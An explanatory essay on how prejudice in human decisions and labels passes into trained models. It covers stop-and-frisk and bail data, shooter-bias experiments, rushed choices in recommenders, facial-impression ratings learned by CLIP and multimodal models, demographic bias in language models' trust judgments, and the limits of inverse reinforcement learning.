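Removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the applications was only a partial remedy. Given one redacted application from a man and one from a woman, a model could still tell which was which about 81% of the time. Replacing the embeddings with 396 specific measures that admissions staff thought relevant, such as grades in particular courses, worked better. Models that used these measures showed almost no bias and chose stronger classes, as judged by the original scores. The test favoured this method, though, because staff at the same programme supplied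 both the criteria and the scores that counted as true. Even with suitable criteria, prejudiced labels can distort the weights. If women do more public service, for instance, a model trained on scores biased against women will give public service too little weight.

### A simulation with New York searches

Rambachan and Roth tried out their theorems on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police could stop, question and search people in the street. The records cover over four million stops and more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. The researchers kept only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people and split these searches at random into two parts.

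On one part of the data, they fitted a formula for the chance of finding contraband, using the person's race, age, sex and build, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop. On the other part, they treated a search as though it had never happened if its estimated chance was below a threshold, and they varied how much lower the threshold was for Black people. They always kept half of the searches, but the share that were of Black people ranged from 80% to 95%. They then trained models on the remaining data but withheld the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for the unrecorded cues.

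As the simulated prejudice increased, the model of contraband among those searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more of them there. The theorems therefore hold up in a finite, messy dataset. But the simulated officers were designed to follow the formula, so the simulation cannot show that real officers choose whom to search in this way. The data also included only searches that real officers had already decided to make.

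These models used race as an input, which the law may forbid. If the other features reveal every person's race with certainty, leaving it out changes nothing. If they are even slightly less reliable, the effect can go to people of another race. Consider a model whose only input is the district, in a city where nearly all Black residents live in the north and nearly all white residents in the south. If officers who are more prejudiced search additional low-risk Black people in the south, the contraband rate recorded there falls, which mainly benefits the white people who live there. If the additional searches happen in the north, Black residents benefit. Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce racial discrimination.

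### Whether real decision-makers fit the model

Bias reversal depends on the officer having useful information that the database doesn't record. If the database contained everything he used to decide whom to search, people with identical records would be equally risky, and a model trained on the people he searched would estimate risk correctly however prejudiced he was.

The cues may also be less useful than officers think. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to predict judges' bail decisions and concluded that judges appear to treat noise as signal. Rambachan and Roth prove that bias reversal still occurs when officers' estimates contain some random error. But if the cues are worthless, the people an officer searches are no riskier than others with the same recorded features, so his prejudice cannot cause bias reversal.

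Another assumption is that prejudice only lowers the search threshold for one group. This covers some mistaken beliefs as well as dislike, because an officer who overestimates the risk of everyone in B by ten percentage points will make the same searches as one with a τ of 0.1. It does not cover prejudice that makes someone worse at judging differences between members of a group. Suppose an interviewer is good at judging candidates from her own background but can barely distinguish strong from weak candidates in another group, and she hires the same share of each. Her hires from the unfamiliar group will be close to that group's average, while those from her own will be well above average. A model trained on their performance will then rate the unfamiliar group lower, even if its applicants were just as good. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgments that are noisier for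 one group, may lead to different conclusions.

Prejudice can also survive an attempt to remove it. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) used stop-and-frisk records to predict who was carrying a weapon. They adjusted the cut-off for each racial group until the rule targeted 11% of the innocent people from every group in the records. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the rule still targeted 11% of innocent white people, but 14% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent White Hispanic people. They explain that police had stopped some groups on weaker grounds, so the innocent people from those groups looked less suspicious in the records. A cut-off that targets 11% of them can target a much larger share of the innocent people in the whole group.

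The exact percentages are uncertain. To calculate them, Kallus and Zhou had to assume that people of the same race in the same precinct are alike in their other recorded features whether or not the police stopped them. This assumption is doubtful because those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion.

Kallus and Zhou's result is compatible with bias reversal. Rambachan and Roth ask how an unadjusted model would change if the officers had been less prejudiced, while Kallus and Zhou ask whether an adjusted model's errors fall equally on each group in the city. A model could treat Black people no worse than it would have if the officers had been unprejudiced, and still make more mistakes about them than about white people.

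### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers recorded their findings honestly. In the worked example, if officers falsely reported contraband on 10% of the innocent people they searched in B, the recorded rate for B would rise from 35% to 41.5%, above the 40% for A, and the reversal would disappear.

False reports like these are an extreme case of label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the term for any systematic error in measuring the outcome that matters. Arrests are a biased measure of crime if police patrol some districts more heavily, and medical spending is a biased measure of need if some patients have less access to care. Label bias makes recorded outcomes misleading, unlike the problem of selective labels, where some outcomes are missing. *Falsifying Discriminant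 Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that a model can meet a fairness criterion while predicting the wrong quantity, so checking that it treats groups equally may not expose label bias.

With label bias, giving a model more information can make it worse. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. But he is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests will score him as riskier if it has his address. If living there has little effect on whether people commit crimes, deleting the address will make the model better at predicting crime, even though it will be worse at predicting arrests.

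Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this for models in which a feature has a linear effect. A developer should leave a feature out if, after accounting for the model's other inputs, it is linked to the recorded outcome in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. Their best evidence comes from patient data, which let them check predictions of spending against later illness. A model with 128 inputs found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases than a model with 150, which added past spending and demographic details. The smaller model also selected more Black patients, whatever the number of places available. In most areas nobody has the true outcome to check against, so a developer has to decide what to leave out based on a theory of how the labels came to be wrong.

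### Estimating the outcomes nobody saw

The officer in the worked example left 60% of A alone. The share of A carrying contraband could be anywhere from 16%, if all those people were innocent, to 76%, if none were. For B, the range is 21% to 61%. Because the ranges overlap, the records alone can't show which group carries more. Such records can also mislead someone who is only testing a model. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

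Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what one can still conclude from such incomplete records. They measure accuracy by the number of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the rates of each decision are across groups. Sometimes the records are enough to prove that an existing yes-or-no rule could be improved, whatever the missing outcomes were. Their method then produces a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They have not yet published applications to real data.

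A random sample of searches would fill the gap, but would mean searching people without grounds. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses something close to a random experiment in New York's bail courts. Judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or been arrested again. The courts assign judges more or less at random among cases from the same time and place, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the true rate. No judge does, but some release 85% or more, so the researchers estimate the true rate by extending the trend across judges. For example, if misconduct were 28% among defendants released by judges who free 70% of them, and 30% for judges who free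 80%, a straight line would give 34% for a judge who freed everyone. The estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges.

Arnold and colleagues defined discrimination as a difference in average risk scores between Black and white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct if released. They first trained a conventional model on released defendants, using 12 facts about their records and current charges but not their race. The model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than equally risky white defendants, a gap of about 8%.

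Correcting for the missing outcomes cut the model's mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed this gap. Most of the discrimination therefore came from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction at the same true risk, a difference that past bias in policing and prosecution could produce. Each input contributes to the gap this difference multiplied by the input's weight in the model. If a prior conviction were ten percentage points more common among Black defendants of equal risk and added 0.2 to the score, it would contribute two percentage points.

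The remedy was to estimate the difference for every input and subtract it from Black defendants' values before training. This removed the gap by construction, and the model's error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The bail results also show how limited bias reversal can be in practice. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, those they release should be unusually safe, which should lower Black defendants' scores in general. Any such reduction was too small to offset the effect of the other inputs.

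The method uses race explicitly in order to treat equally risky people alike, and Arnold and colleagues say its legal status in the US is unclear. The labels may also be biased, because rearrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what defendants do. Missed court dates depend less on police discretion, and the researchers got similar results when they trained the adjusted model on missed court dates alone.

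## Snap judgments and first impressions as training data

Perceptive Automata asked its viewers for quick answers, whereas a bail judge can read the file before deciding. Psychologists call fast judgments made with little deliberation "automatic" and those that someone has thought over "considered". If people show more prejudice in their automatic judgments, a developer might make a less prejudiced model by giving the same labellers more time. Whether that would work depends on how haste affects people's answers and how training on those answers affects the model's judgments.

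### The shooter experiments

In February 1999, New York police officers looking for a rape suspect saw Amadou Diallo, a West African immigrant, standing in the doorway of his building. They ordered him not to move. He reached into his pocket, and they fired 41 shots and killed him. He was unarmed. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) used a simple video game to test whether a man's race affects decisions of this kind.

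In the game, a man appears without warning in a photograph of a park, a station or a street. He holds either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet, and the player has to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Half of the Black men and half of the White men are armed, so race does not predict who has a gun.

Forty students, nearly all of them White, played with a limit of 850 milliseconds per man. They made few mistakes, but they were about 10 milliseconds faster to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and about 10 milliseconds slower to spare an unarmed one. The researchers then cut the limit to 630 milliseconds for another group of students, and the bias moved from speed to mistakes. In every 20 encounters with unarmed men, these students shot an average of 3.3 if the men were Black and 2.4 if they were White. In every 20 encounters with armed men, they failed to shoot 1.5 Black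 men and 2.5 White men. (The researchers had left out six confusing pictures, including one of a man with a gun-like stripe on his shorts. With those pictures included, the gap for unarmed men was no longer statistically significant.)

To work out where the mistakes came from, Correll and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. It assumes that each man looks threatening to some degree and that the player shoots whenever the apparent threat passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the player:

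*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

*H* is the share of armed men the player shoots, *F* is the share of unarmed men he shoots, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher *d′* means he is better at telling guns from phones, and a lower *c* means he shoots on less evidence. In the 630-millisecond game, *d′* was 2.47 for White men and 2.48 for Black men, while *c* was 0.03 for White men and −0.24 for Black men. The students told guns from phones equally well for both groups, but they shot Black men on weaker evidence. The guard likewise held B shoppers to a harsher standard when he challenged them at a lower chance of theft. In the game, no difference in base rates could excuse the harsher standard.

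The thresholds for Black and White men were 0.08 apart when students had 850 milliseconds to respond, and 0.27 apart when they had 630. Time pressure therefore seems to have made the bias worse, but the two groups were made up of different students, and the hurried group also played for more money and faced a heavier penalty for responding late.

Personal prejudice did not seem to explain the bias. Among 45 students who filled in questionnaires, the bias was unrelated to how prejudiced they were or to their own belief that Black people are more violent. It was correlated with how strongly they thought other White Americans believed this (r = 0.37). When the researchers tested adults at bus stations and shopping malls in Denver, 25 Black adults showed about as much bias as 21 White adults. These samples are small, but if knowing a stereotype is enough to produce the bias, a developer could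 recruit diverse labellers who reject the stereotype and still collect biased labels.

### Later tests of shooter bias

In 2015, the psychologists Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies of this kind. They found that people were quicker to shoot armed Black targets, slower to hold fire on unarmed ones, and more willing overall to shoot Black targets, according to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026) describes a similar bias against Arab men among police officers and civilians, though the effects were small.

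According to *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, the bias shows up more reliably in mistakes when players have 630 milliseconds to respond, and in response times when they have 850. The longer limit could help developers a lot, because most training sets record what people answered but not how long they took. A system that gives fast answers more weight, as Perceptive Automata's could, would reintroduce some of the bias, since answers that fit the stereotype come faster. The effect would probably be tiny, because a 10-millisecond difference is about 2% of a typical response time in the game.

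Practice also seems to reduce bias. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared police officers with members of the communities they served. Both groups were slower to respond correctly to unarmed Black men and armed White men. The civilians also used a lower threshold for shooting Black men, but the officers did not. An experiment in which students received training also supported this effect of practice. People who are used to a task may therefore supply less biased labels under the same time pressure.

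*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, 2025) complicates this account with a more realistic test, in which 659 Milwaukee officers used a realistic handgun to respond to video scenes. They were more likely to shoot an unarmed suspect by mistake if he was Black, but only when he was not behaving antagonistically. In his review on Replication Index, *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack estimates that these mistakes were about 1.5 times as likely for Black suspects, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 2. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference came from how officers took in evidence once the suspect produced an object, not from an initial readiness to shoot. If so, the officers' bias affected how they read the scene, and asking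 them to be more cautious might not remove it.

Other results are less consistent. Participants in *Pulling away from the trigger* shot armed Black men more often than armed White men but showed no racial difference in how often they shot unarmed men, possibly because questions about their racial attitudes had made them wary. *Top-down racial biases in size perception* (2025) failed to replicate an earlier finding that people overestimate the size of Black men's bodies.

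*The geography of the shooter bias*, which tested 2,043 people, confirmed the bias in the group's response times, but individual scores were unreliable and had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.10 with people's own stereotypes and prejudice. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) note in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures* that the shooter game, the Implicit Association Test and a task in which people identify weapons also tend to agree poorly with one another. A developer could not sensibly use any of these tests to pick out biased labellers and drop their answers.

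### Choosing films in a hurry

The shooter studies measured people's answers but did not train anything on them. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, did both. They were interested in recommender systems, which watch what people click on and use this to decide what to show them next. Designers of these systems usually assume that people choose what they want. Agan and colleagues start from the idea that a click also depends on how much thought went into it, which they write as

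Pr(click) = logit⁻¹[*u*(1 − *b* × *g*)]

Here *u* is how much the user would value the item, and *g* is 1 if it comes from someone outside her group and 0 if it comes from someone in it. The bias *b* is larger when she chooses fast, and logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. Suppose *u* is 2 for two posts, one from her own group and one from outside it. She clicks on the in-group post 88% of the time and, if *b* is 0.25, the out-group post 82% of the time. An algorithm that uses only her clicks will estimate that she values the out-group post less.

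In the experiments, participants chose four films from a list of 42 and would then get a link to watch one. Each film carried a real review under an invented name, such as "Amanda A.", which suggested the recommender's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so film quality could not explain a preference for some recommenders. They told some participants that they had five minutes, that this was not much time, and that a clock would count down in milliseconds. They told the rest that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty.

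The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. Both were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The inputs were ten facts about the film, the recommender and the user, including the race and gender of both people. Both algorithms ranked films for one group of people whose choices were in neither training set.

| Participants | Condition | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking |
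|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people of mixed race and gender | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| 981 people of mixed race and gender | Unhurried | 1.4 points | About 1 place |
| 753 white men | Rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |
| 753 white men | Unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |

The results from the mixed group fit the theory well. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film when someone from their own group recommended it, a large effect given that they picked out-group films less than a fifth of the time. For unhurried participants the difference was 1.4 points, significant only at the 10% level. The algorithm trained on rushed choices favoured own-group recommenders more than twice as much as the algorithm trained on unhurried choices did.

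The results for white men are harder to explain. Neither the rushed men nor those with plenty of time showed a statistically significant gap in their choices, and the gap was slightly larger among those with plenty of time. Yet both algorithms clearly favoured own-group recommenders, and the one trained on rushed choices did so more. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too faint to detect in the choices themselves. That is possible, but more biased choices cannot simply have produced a more biased algorithm, because the more biased algorithm was trained on the choices with the smaller gap.

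### How averaging makes a faint bias systematic

Suppose two films are equally appealing, but only one is recommended by a member of the viewer's own group. People pick that film 14% of the time and the other 13% of the time, and the two choices are independent. Among people who pick exactly one of the films, 52% pick the own-group film, which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. An algorithm that has learned the two rates ranks the own-group film higher every time.

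In Agan and colleagues' notation, a choice is

*c* = α + δ*g* + *x* + *z*

where δ is the effect of group membership, *x* is the effect of the features the algorithm has on record, and *z* is everything else, such as the user's mood or a film she saw last week. In the raw choices, *z* varies so much that it hides δ. The algorithm has no record of *z*, so it predicts α + δ*g* + *x*, the average for items of that kind. The size of δ has not changed, but with *z* gone it accounts for a larger share of the differences that decide the order.

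The effect of δ on rank depends on how much the other features separate the items. In a list of 40 films, half of them with own-group recommenders, the predicted rates might otherwise be spread evenly from 10% to 20%. A one-percentage-point bonus for the own-group films would then open an average gap of about four places between the two groups. If the algorithm had less information about the films and its predictions ranged only from 10% to 12%, the same bonus would open a gap of about 15 places. A small prejudice can therefore produce a large gap in rank when an algorithm has poor information about individuals.

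Averaging also spreads some people's bias to others. If one user in five picks own-group films five percentage points more often and the other four have no preference, the average preference is one percentage point. Unless the algorithm can tell these users apart, it will rank out-group films lower for all five.

An algorithm can amplify chance patterns in its training data as well as prejudice. If the people in a training set happened to pick slightly more own-group films, an algorithm could turn that coincidence into a consistent preference. A significant gap in the rankings shows that this algorithm favours own-group recommenders, but not that one trained on new participants' choices would do the same. This may be why the effect of hurry differed between the white men's choices and the algorithms trained on them. Training many algorithms on new samples of participants would help to test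 this explanation.

The same mathematics applies when researchers average people instead of clicks. In *The geography of the shooter bias*, correlations with shooter bias rose to between 0.22 and 0.34 when researchers replaced individual measures of stereotypes and prejudice with regional averages. Averaging would likewise have cancelled out the personal quirks of Perceptive Automata's viewers and kept whatever they had in common, including any stereotype. However, the company's network predicted ratings rather than ranking pedestrians, so a one-point bias in the ratings would stay at one point until the car applied a cut-off.

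### Facebook's two rankings

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook, which uses one algorithm to order friends' posts in its News Feed and another to suggest new friends under "People You May Know". Users presumably give less thought to scrolling past a post than to adding a friend. In a survey, 300 users reported deliberating more about friends than about posts on all nine measures, but the difference on a simple combined index was a modest 0.22 standard deviations.

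For the main audit, 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom. They looked at the first 60 posts in their feed and rated how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person, while an interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those from their own racial group 1.19 places higher on average. Interviewers also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions for 436 of the users and found no detectable gap. The data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

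Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, News Feed ranked posts from a user's own group 1.11 places higher than posts from the other group. The gap in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of 0.8.

American users' own ratings hardly favoured their own group. Among 104 users who also showed interviewers their recent activity, own-group friends had written 44.7% of the ten posts the users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their News Feed and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to. Agan and colleagues describe a "double penalty", in which the ranking shows people fewer out-group posts and people then pass over more of those they see.

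These audits are suggestive, but the two rankings differ in much more than how carefully people make the choices behind them. Nobody outside Facebook knows exactly what data either algorithm uses. The researchers also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. People may know more members of their own group, so comparing only equally familiar suggestions could hide an advantage for that group. And a ranking of the first 60 suggestions can't show whom Facebook left out altogether.

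Friendship could also explain the gap. News Feed may promote posts by people with whom a user often exchanges comments, and those people may mostly belong to her own group. The researchers found that the gap remained among posts from people outside the family, but those people could include close friends. Dishonest ratings are an unlikely explanation. None of the 50 participants the researchers asked had guessed that the study was about race, and to hide a preference, participants would have had to keep count across dozens of posts.

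The laboratory results are therefore better evidence about haste than the Facebook results, and they support a limited conclusion. Slower choices can give a model less prejudice to learn when people do not endorse the prejudice and have something better to go on. An employer who has thought carefully and still prefers not to hire foreigners will supply considered labels that are just as prejudiced. (Agan and colleagues also suggest correcting rankings with users' stated preferences, which requires a way to infer what people want from behaviour that doesn't always show it.)

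### A million first impressions

People who take longer to choose a film can use the time to read reviews, but looking longer at a photograph of a stranger's face gives them no more information about his honesty. More time would therefore not turn a first impression into a good label, and a careful judge would decline to give one.

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, collected first impressions in order to study them. They used a neural network to generate 1,004 realistic faces, and 4,157 people on Mechanical Turk rated them on 34 attributes, including age, weight, trustworthiness, intelligence and belief in God. At least 30 people rated each face on each attribute, for a total of 1.02 million ratings. Most participants finished 120 ratings in under 20 minutes, or less than ten seconds per rating.

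The network describes every face with 512 numbers, *z*₁ to *z*₅₁₂. Peterson and colleagues predicted the average rating for an attribute with a weighted sum:

*y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*₅₁₂*z*₅₁₂

For most attributes, the formula accounted for between half and four-fifths of the variation in average ratings of faces that were not used to fit it. The formula can also be used to alter faces. Adding a multiple of the trustworthiness weights to the numbers that represent a face produces a more trustworthy-looking version of it, and altering a face to look smarter sometimes added glasses. About 1,000 new participants mostly rated the altered faces as the formula predicted.

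Peterson and colleagues warn that these impressions have "no necessary correspondence" to what the people in the pictures are like. They reflect biases and stereotypes that the raters share. This is unusually clear in this dataset because the faces don't belong to real people, so the raters had no actual honesty or faith to detect. One attribute was "looks like you". The formula could partly predict the average answer even though no face can look like everybody, probably because the raters, about seven in ten of whom were White, looked more alike than the faces did.

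If a company building a tenant-screening tool labels the formula's output "trustworthiness", the accuracy figures stay the same, but the company is now making a claim about the tenant without evidence.

### Learning impressions from the web

Models can pick up first impressions even if nobody collects ratings for them. CLIP is a type of model, first released by OpenAI in 2021, that learns from pictures and captions on the web. It turns each picture and each piece of text into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when a picture and a caption belong together. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, gave Peterson's faces to 43 CLIP models and scored each face like this:

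score = cos(face, "a photo of someone who is outgoing") − cos(face, "a photo of someone who is shy")

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers match. They then checked whether the faces a model scored as outgoing were the ones people had rated as outgoing, and did the same for the other 33 attributes.

The models matched human impressions most closely on attributes about which people agreed with one another. The correlation between human agreement and what the models had learned was between 0.72 and 0.76 across the three model families. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the more widely a society shares an impression, the more faithfully a model trained on that society's pictures and captions will reproduce it.

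Part of that correlation may arise simply because raters' average is mostly noise when they disagree, and no model can match noise. The attributes with the most agreement also include age, gender and happiness, which are visible in a picture and which captions often mention. But visibility does not explain everything. Neither trustworthiness nor sexuality is visible in a face, yet models trained on 2.3 billion pictures matched human impressions of both considerably better than models trained on about 400 million.

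Later work suggests that bias depends more on the choice of training data than on scale. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) extended the comparison to 131 CLIP models and found that training data predicted their bias. In *Data Matters Most* (2025), a larger image-processing network reduced gender bias in OpenAI's CLIP but increased both gender and racial bias in OpenCLIP, an open version trained on different pictures. Changing a model's size is therefore not a reliable way to reduce its prejudice.

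In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on generated faces that differed in one respect at a time. Age, gender and race all affected CLIP's impressions, and the results for Black women were especially extreme. But facial expression mattered more than age, and lighting mattered as much as age. Researchers who compare ordinary photographs of two groups could therefore mistake a difference in how often people smile for a difference in how the model treats the groups.

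### Attractiveness in multimodal models

Newer multimodal models, which can answer questions about a picture in words, also encode human-like impressions of faces. *Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics* (2026) found that these models' internal representations matched human ratings of trustworthiness and attractiveness, and showed similar differences between demographic groups.

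Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, tested how a person's attractiveness affects a model's answers. They took photographs of 462 people and made a second version of each using a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96% of the people more attractive after filtering and none less so. The researchers showed the pictures one at a time to seven open models and asked them to choose between two words, such as "confident" and "insecure". They averaged the answers across every ordering of the options so that the order wouldn't affect the results.

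On average, filtering changed the models' answers by a statistically significant amount in 86% of the 91 scenarios. In 95% of the scenarios that tested for it, the models showed the "halo effect" seen in studies of people, in which observers credit attractive people with unrelated virtues. These results are good evidence that appearance alone changed the answers, because they compare filtered and unfiltered images of the same person. But attractiveness may not have been the only cause, since a filter that smooths skin may also make someone look younger or more feminine.

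The percentages also give the share of scenarios that showed an effect, not the size of the effects. The models had to pick an answer, whereas a deployed system might refuse to guess a stranger's character from a photograph. All seven models were small, with 4 to 13 billion parameters. Gulati and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-4, partly because the owners of the photographs forbid sending the images to such services.

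### Whom language models trust

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) used written descriptions of people instead of faces. Each description came with a decision that depends on trust, such as how much to lend a business owner, how much to donate to someone starting a charity, or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, kindness and integrity, along with age, gender and religion. Five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 43,200 answers in all, and 1,000 people answered the same kinds of questions.

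Models and people both trusted competent and honest people more, but the models reacted more strongly. In a scenario about rating a senior manager, describing the manager as competent raised the models' rating by an average of 3.58 points and people's by 1.57. The models were less prone to a halo effect, however. People tended to see someone competent as kind and honest too, while the models kept these qualities more separate.

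Demographic details mattered most when money was involved. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description. Depending on the model, a Jewish applicant received between $2,000 and $14,000 more than a Christian one, and a 60-year-old could receive a donation up to $1,700 larger than a 20-year-old would. In the manager scenario, only GPT-4o mini showed much demographic bias. A developer who tested a model only on that scenario could wrongly conclude that it was safe to use for loans.

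Lerman and Dover report that these biases were stronger and more systematic in the models than in people. However, their comparison was more likely to detect bias in the models. Each model answered each scenario about 1,700 times, while only about 200 people answered each one, assuming the researchers divided them evenly. People's answers were also much more scattered. In the donation scenario, competence, kindness and integrity together explained less than 1% of the variation in what people gave. With answers that noisy, a human bias of several thousand dollars could have gone unnoticed. People may also hide their prejudices when they answer surveys.

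If the models really are more biased than these participants, the extra bias did not come from copying people like them. It may come from the models' training text, which many other people wrote over many years, or from later stages of training. Lerman and Dover could not tell which, because the companies publish too little about either. The models also differed from one another, and details that changed some models' answers by thousands of dollars had little effect on others. A bank that switched models could change which applicants are at a disadvantage without changing its lending policy.

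## Inferring what people want from biased behaviour

Someone who picks a film in a hurry may favour recommenders from her own group without wanting to, and a system that copies her choices will favour them too. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might avoid this, because it is designed to infer the goals behind people's choices. If prejudice is a mistake people make while pursuing decent goals, a system that learned only the goals could avoid repeating the mistake, but it would first need some way to tell mistakes from goals.

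### From choices to rewards

An IRL program starts with a provisional reward function and records of what people did in various situations. It uses the reward function to estimate the value of each available action, counting both the immediate reward and likely later rewards. It then adjusts the reward function until these values fit what people did.

The comparison requires an assumption about how people choose. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the first IRL algorithms looked for the reward function under which a person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

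P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × *Q*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, someone with a β of 0 picks the better option half the time, someone with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 5 almost always picks it. Researchers call a person who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily rational". The program searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

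Rohin Shah, a computer scientist who has tried to improve on this assumption, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that it is reasonable when little is known about the person. It treats any action as possible and better actions as more likely. But it also treats mistakes as random. Chance is a poor explanation for a mistake that people make every time, so the program will tend to infer that they wanted to do it.

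### Giving way to some people more than others

Suppose drivers give way to pedestrians from group A 60% of the time and to those from group B 45% of the time, at the same crossings and in the same traffic. If driving on is worth 0 and nothing that happens later matters, the formula becomes

reward for giving way = (1/β) × ln(share who give way ÷ share who drive on)

With β = 1, giving way to someone from A is worth ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or 0.41, and giving way to someone from B is worth ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55), or −0.20. The inferred value is 0.61 lower for B, so the prejudice is now part of the goals the program has inferred.

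A car that pursues these goals may treat B worse than the drivers did. In the formula, drivers choose somewhat at random, but engineers usually want a car to take the best action every time. Under these goals, giving way ranks above driving on for people in A and below it for people in B, so the car would stop for everyone in A and nobody in B. A car that simply copied the drivers' rates would keep the gap at 15 percentage points.

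But perhaps the drivers notice 80% of pedestrians from A and only 60% of those from B. They drive past anyone they miss, and give way to 75% of the people they notice in either group. They then give way to 60% of A (0.8 × 0.75) and 45% of B (0.6 × 0.75), as before. This time giving way is worth ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or 1.10, for both groups. A car that had this goal and detected both groups equally well would stop for everyone.

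If the drivers noticed only half of B, they must have given way to 90% of those they noticed. Giving way to B would then be worth 2.20, twice as much as giving way to A. The same records therefore fit drivers who value giving way to B less than, as much as, or more than giving way to A.

An engineer could try to settle the matter by tracking the drivers' eyes. That would be useful evidence, but interpreting it requires further assumptions, for example that a driver who looked at a pedestrian also noticed him, and that a driver who looked away didn't do so on purpose to avoid stopping.

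### Why watching for longer does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which contains her goals, and a planner *p*, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all her skills and errors. Her behaviour π is what the planner produces from the reward function:

*p*(*R*) = π

Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it receives. More observation doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

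Take a driver who always gives way to A and never to B. At least five explanations fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | Her goals | How she acts on them | What a car with her goals would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | None, since every outcome is worth 0 | Behaves this way whatever her goals are | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for each thing she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest reward | Give way only to A |
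| Anti-greedy | −1 for each thing she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest reward | Give way only to B |
| Inattentive | Everyone should get across | Pursues her goals but overlooks B | Give way to both |
| Inattentive, reversed | Nobody should get across | Works against her goals but overlooks B | Give way to neither |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "degenerate", fit the behaviour without explaining it. Yet a car built on one of them could do anything from ignoring everybody to reversing the driver's prejudice.

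When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The degenerate explanations add only a line or two of code to that information, so they are about as short as possible.

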